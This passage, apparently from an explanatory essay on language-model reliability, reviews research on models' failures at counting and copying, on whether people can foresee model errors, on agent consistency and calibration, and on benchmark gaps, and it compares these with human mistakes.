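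### Counting letters and copying text

Some failures that look absurd to people come from how a model receives text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly. A model may receive the word as four tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as eight letters, so to count the Ds it has to use spellings learned in training. The ideal reader would have to do the same if it received text as tokens.

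DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, so the improvement probably came from a better method rather than more data about spelling. Reasoning models now mostly avoid this failure.

Frontier language models still fail at some simple tasks. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of two repeated symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three often made mistakes, even though the strings fit easily within their input limits. They often copied fewer than half of the longer strings exactly. They also failed to copy many lists of a few hundred measurements when the values rose and fell in a regular cycle.

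Wen and colleagues think that models copy partly by matching recent symbols, much as the induction heads described earlier do. Suppose a model is copying 01100111 and has just written 011. It looks for 011 in the original to see what comes next, but 011 appears there twice, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the model can easily continue from the wrong place. In one experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the strings became more repetitive.

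A safer way to copy a string is to keep track of one's position, as a person does by moving a finger along a line of digits. This is awkward for a standard transformer, which represents positions mainly by how far apart two tokens are. The distance back to the symbol being copied depends on the string's length, so it is about 50 places for a string of 50 symbols and about 2,000 for a string of 2,000. The model therefore has to work with a different distance for each length.

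Wen and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for a standard transformer to copy correctly over a wide range of lengths. Current designs can therefore support correct copying, but training doesn't reliably produce it. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on copying, it still failed.

They then changed how a model represents positions, so that each token has a row and a column, like a cell in a table. If the copy begins on a new line, each symbol belongs directly below its original, whatever the length of the string. They trained small models with and without this change on strings of up to 100 symbols. The standard models failed on longer strings, but a one-layer model with the change made no mistakes copying strings more than 1,000 times as long as those in training.

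The strings in these tests were deliberately repetitive, so the results don't mean that frontier models can't copy an ordinary paragraph. A model that can run code can copy a file without reproducing it symbol by symbol. But the failure matters when a model has to copy a long list of similar readings into a report and nobody checks every value.

### When failures and data hunger have the same cause

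In the copying experiment, a model that represents positions in the standard way needs training examples of many lengths and still fails outside the range it has seen. The same short examples are enough for a model with a more suitable representation. This suggests that the standard model's need for more data and its mistakes both result from a design that makes the right rule hard to learn, whereas critics usually assume that the need for data causes the mistakes.

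The reversal curse also fits this pattern. Next-token prediction gives a model practice in only one direction, so the model needs a second sentence, stating the fact in the other order, to learn what a person learns from one. If that sentence never appears in training, the model fails. GPT-4's trouble with unusual ciphers may fit too, because a learner that had learned the general rule would have needed fewer examples and made fewer mistakes. These failures are therefore evidence that models learn less from their data than they could.

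The other failures are weaker evidence of data inefficiency. A perfectly efficient learner with the same training objective would still invent birthdays. Errors in counting letters depend on how text is split into tokens, and the orbit network's training didn't require it to learn Newton's law. Errors caused by irrelevant details are a mixed case, because the training problems encouraged a shortcut that the models had learned enough to avoid.

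If a model's failure and its need for so much data have the same cause, developers may be able to fix both with a better design or objective. If they only add examples of the cases people have noticed, the model will improve on those cases but may fail in the same way on others.

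## Whether people can foresee where models fail

The reliability version of the objection depends partly on whether people can foresee a model's failures, which is separate from how often the model fails.

Suppose that two systems each process 1,000 insurance claims and get 90% of them right. Staff can tell in advance which 200 claims are hard. System A makes all 100 of its mistakes on hard claims. System B makes its mistakes at random, so about 20 are on hard claims and 80 on easy ones. If a reviewer checks and corrects the hard claims, no mistakes remain in A's work, but about 80 remain in B's. To get B's mistakes down to about ten, the reviewer would have to check 900 claims, so the system would save little work.

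*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish a system like A from a system like B. The difference also has little to do with whether a system resembles a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha et al., 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. This doesn't confuse people. They can rely on a tool with very uneven abilities as long as they know what it does well and badly.

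### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people judge it from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They gathered 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections that cover subjects from law to logic puzzles.

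For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change at all. When they did change, the inference was sometimes badly wrong. For example, one Llama model correctly tracked which position Claire was playing after some soccer players swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could track Alice's position too, but it couldn't.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple case to explain how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is only good for arithmetic. After seeing the second solve a multivariable problem, the user trusts it with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gets all 100 of its questions right, while the second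 gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth one point and a mistake costs $c$ points, their totals are

$$100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 200 - 100c,$$

so the more capable model does worse whenever a mistake costs more than a right answer is worth.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate people's judgments and used it to score eight models on how well they matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever a right answer seems more than 50% likely. For a cautious user who requires 99%, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392.

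That reversal could be due to chance, because the difference is small and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on people's estimated confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong, and the two scores correspond to a confidence of roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The results are better evidence that people trust every model's wrong answers too much than that they trust GPT-4's more.

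Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people misjudge AI because they assume it finds the same things hard as people do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to a sample of people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, though the effect was only about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance.

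People also seem to expect an AI's different abilities to go together. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) kept expecting this even after they had seen evidence against it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users carry their expectations from one task to others. Chatbots encourage this because people use the same window for grammar, travel plans and factual questions.

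### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show why it was unsafe to supervise the models of the time by checking their answers to hard questions and trusting the rest. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They ranked the questions by features that people associate with difficulty, such as the number of carried digits in a sum, and averaged each model's results over 15 ways of wording the request.

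The models generally did worse as the questions got harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But users still needed to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear progress on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. The one fairly safe area for GPT-4 was science questions up to medium difficulty, nearly all of which it got right.

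Early models often produced something that wasn't an answer at all, which at least alerted the user. Once trained to follow instructions, models more often gave plausible wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark models' answers, the markers accepted many wrong ones. They were reliable enough to serve as a safeguard only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

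These results seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found no relation between human difficulty and ChatGPT's mistakes. The range of questions may explain the conflict. The sums in the Nature study had anywhere from one digit to a hundred, whereas school mathematics problems vary much less. Human difficulty could therefore predict a model's mistakes well across a wide range of questions but poorly within a single exam.

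Zhou and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length or use tools. They later posted dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and we can't tell from them how common the failures were.

### Easy questions and newer models

Tests of newer models with different questions show similar failures. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from a team that included Google DeepMind researchers, reports that reasoning models failed on well-known puzzles that the team had changed to make the answer trivial.

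The best-known example from 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 42 answered "walk". He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found that six of seven downloadable models favoured walking in all six wordings of a similar question. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving, so the short distance seems to have pushed their answers towards walking.

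*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 questions of this kind, in which numbers and practical details draw attention away from something that makes the plan impossible. For example, some plans involve using a lighter 50 metres underwater. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. These failure rates are much higher than those in everyday use because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed.

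Models usually had the relevant knowledge. When Wu and colleagues asked about the missing fact without the distracting task, models that had fallen for the trap could often give it. A user who checks in advance that a model knows lighters don't work underwater may therefore wrongly expect it to avoid the trap.

Some visual tasks are also easy for people and hard for models. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks scored 50.6%, compared with about 90% for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, many involving counting things spread across an image. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

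A score of 3.5% is easier to plan around than one of 50.6%, because someone who knows that a model nearly always fails at a kind of task can avoid using it for that. A model that reads clocks correctly half the time may pass a quick trial and fail later. These tests all predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

On some tasks, how hard people find a problem is a good guide to whether models will fail on it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 problems about which explanation best fits some facts. People averaged 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on problems that at least three quarters got wrong. Someone who found one of these problems confusing would have had good reason to check the model's answer.

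### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each.

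One of their twelve measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. If $p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2.$$

An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy, but over many runs it scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. Its chance of getting a given task right five times in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

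The table summarizes what the team found for each group of measures.

| Quality | How the researchers tested it | Results over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated the same task | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many still had trouble with rewording |
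| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Confidence matched average success better, but was not always better at identifying failures |
| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules and judge the harm | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

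Two collections of tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Consistency must eventually rise if accuracy keeps improving, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But this happens late, as an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task still scores only 0.64 for consistency.

### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

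Users wouldn't need to foresee failures themselves if models reliably warned of them. Reliable warnings require both good calibration and what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, meaning that an agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success came with higher confidence. Random confidence ratings would score 50%.

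Recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Models have therefore improved more at reporting the right average confidence than at picking out their own mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models also tend to be overconfident about which tasks they can solve, both before they start and as they work through tasks with several steps. When the researchers showed them their earlier successes and failures, some models, mainly Claude models, became much less overconfident, though none stopped being overconfident. Models that did better at the tasks were typically no better at predicting which ones they would solve.

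People can sometimes predict a model's errors better than the model can. *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' stated confidence didn't separate their right predictions from their wrong ones, but they were more accurate when human experts rated a result as easier to predict. Such ratings can help a laboratory with experts on hand, but they are less useful to someone who consults a model because they have no expert to ask.

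Part of the overconfidence may come from training, since most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing.

### What benchmarks leave out

A typical benchmark result is one average from one run on a fixed set of questions, so Systems A and B would both get 90%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice because they don't capture the complexity of real tasks.

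Asking a model a question only once can miss inconsistency. Of the eleven models that first answered the car wash question correctly, six failed at least once when Wunderlich asked ten more times. One of them, Perplexity's Sonar, had correctly recommended driving, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. In her essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell notes that researchers who study babies and animals spend years learning to design controls for right answers that come from something other than the ability being tested, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted such methods.

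Leaked test questions can also mislead people about where a model is strong. Suppose that 40% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data and the model gets all of these right, but it gets only 70% of unfamiliar questions right. Its score will be

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%,$$

and a user with new questions will see nearly twice as many mistakes as the score suggests, 30% instead of 18%.

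Most benchmarks also use only one wording of each question, so they would not reveal the drop in scores that Singh and colleagues found when they gave school mathematics problems a new story. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variations, run each task several times and change the surrounding software between runs. These would cost more, but they would give users some of the information they need to decide what to check.

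### People make strange mistakes too

The natural reply is that people are not very predictable either. In Wunderlich's post, 71.5% of 10,000 people said to drive to the car wash, about as often as GPT-5 did. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people simple questions about everyday events, and the participants got only 71% right. Nearly everyone could say what happens to soup on a stove when Ali turns it on, but many got it wrong when the soup was on the table. A second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors.

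Many of the 46 models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested had trouble with the same questions as people. But the stronger models' answers matched the human pattern less closely, including those of GPT-5.2, which got 87% right, and DeepSeek-R1, which got 90%. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may become harder for people to anticipate.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human mistakes are familiar, without claiming that people make fewer of them. People tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know or when they are tired, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Institutions have had a long time to adapt to this. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after surgery. Accounting firms have no similar procedure for catching an excellent accountant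 who briefly loses a concept as basic as money, which is the kind of mistake a language model might make.

They go too far when they say that models' mistakes don't cluster around particular topics. In the Nature study, models do worse on harder questions, and models also fail at some visual tasks almost every time. But their main point still holds, because an organization that checks only what a person would find difficult will miss mistakes like the car wash answer.

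Users might learn a model's weak points with practice, as they do with a colleague. Dreyfuss and Raux had people choose 60 times between a person and an AI to solve mathematics problems, and showed them the result after each choice. The person was right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to use the person for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a plain black box. Most people learned an unfamiliar pattern, but the experiment labelled easy and hard problems by colour, which made the task simpler than real work.

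Teaching people a model's failure patterns can also help them anticipate its errors. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found this effect, but the teaching did not make people and the model more accurate as a team.

What users learn about a model's failures can also go out of date quickly. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Claude went from never getting it right with Opus 4.5 to always getting it right with Opus 4.6. An employee's strengths rarely change this suddenly, but a company that updates its model may have to learn again what the model does well and badly.

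### Intelligence and supervision

Whether a failure is foreseeable depends on the observer as well as the system. If researchers published a complete list of a model's weak points, people could foresee its failures, but the model would be no more intelligent. The fact that people can't foresee a failure therefore doesn't alone count against general intelligence.

A model's failures can count against calling it generally intelligent, and they count just as much when everyone predicted them. A model that can't read a clock lacks an ability most people have, which matters under a definition that requires breadth, like Chen and colleagues'. It may also count against a model if it is bad at judging when it is likely to be wrong, because that judgment is itself a cognitive ability. But people are imperfect at all of this too, so an occasional absurd mistake is weak evidence that a system isn't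 generally intelligent.

Unforeseeable failures count much more directly against using a model unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers widely use coding assistants, even though the assistants make mistakes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it issues refunds or deletes files on its own.

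If checking an insurance claim costs \$20, catching all of system A's mistakes costs \$4,000, because the reviewer needs to check only the hard claims. Catching all the mistakes system B makes costs \$20,000, because the reviewer has to check every claim. B may still be worth using if it saves more than that, or if a program can do the checking, as with a mathematical proof. B is a bad choice where a single mistake can do lasting harm, or where reviewers often accept wrong answers, as they did in the Nature study.
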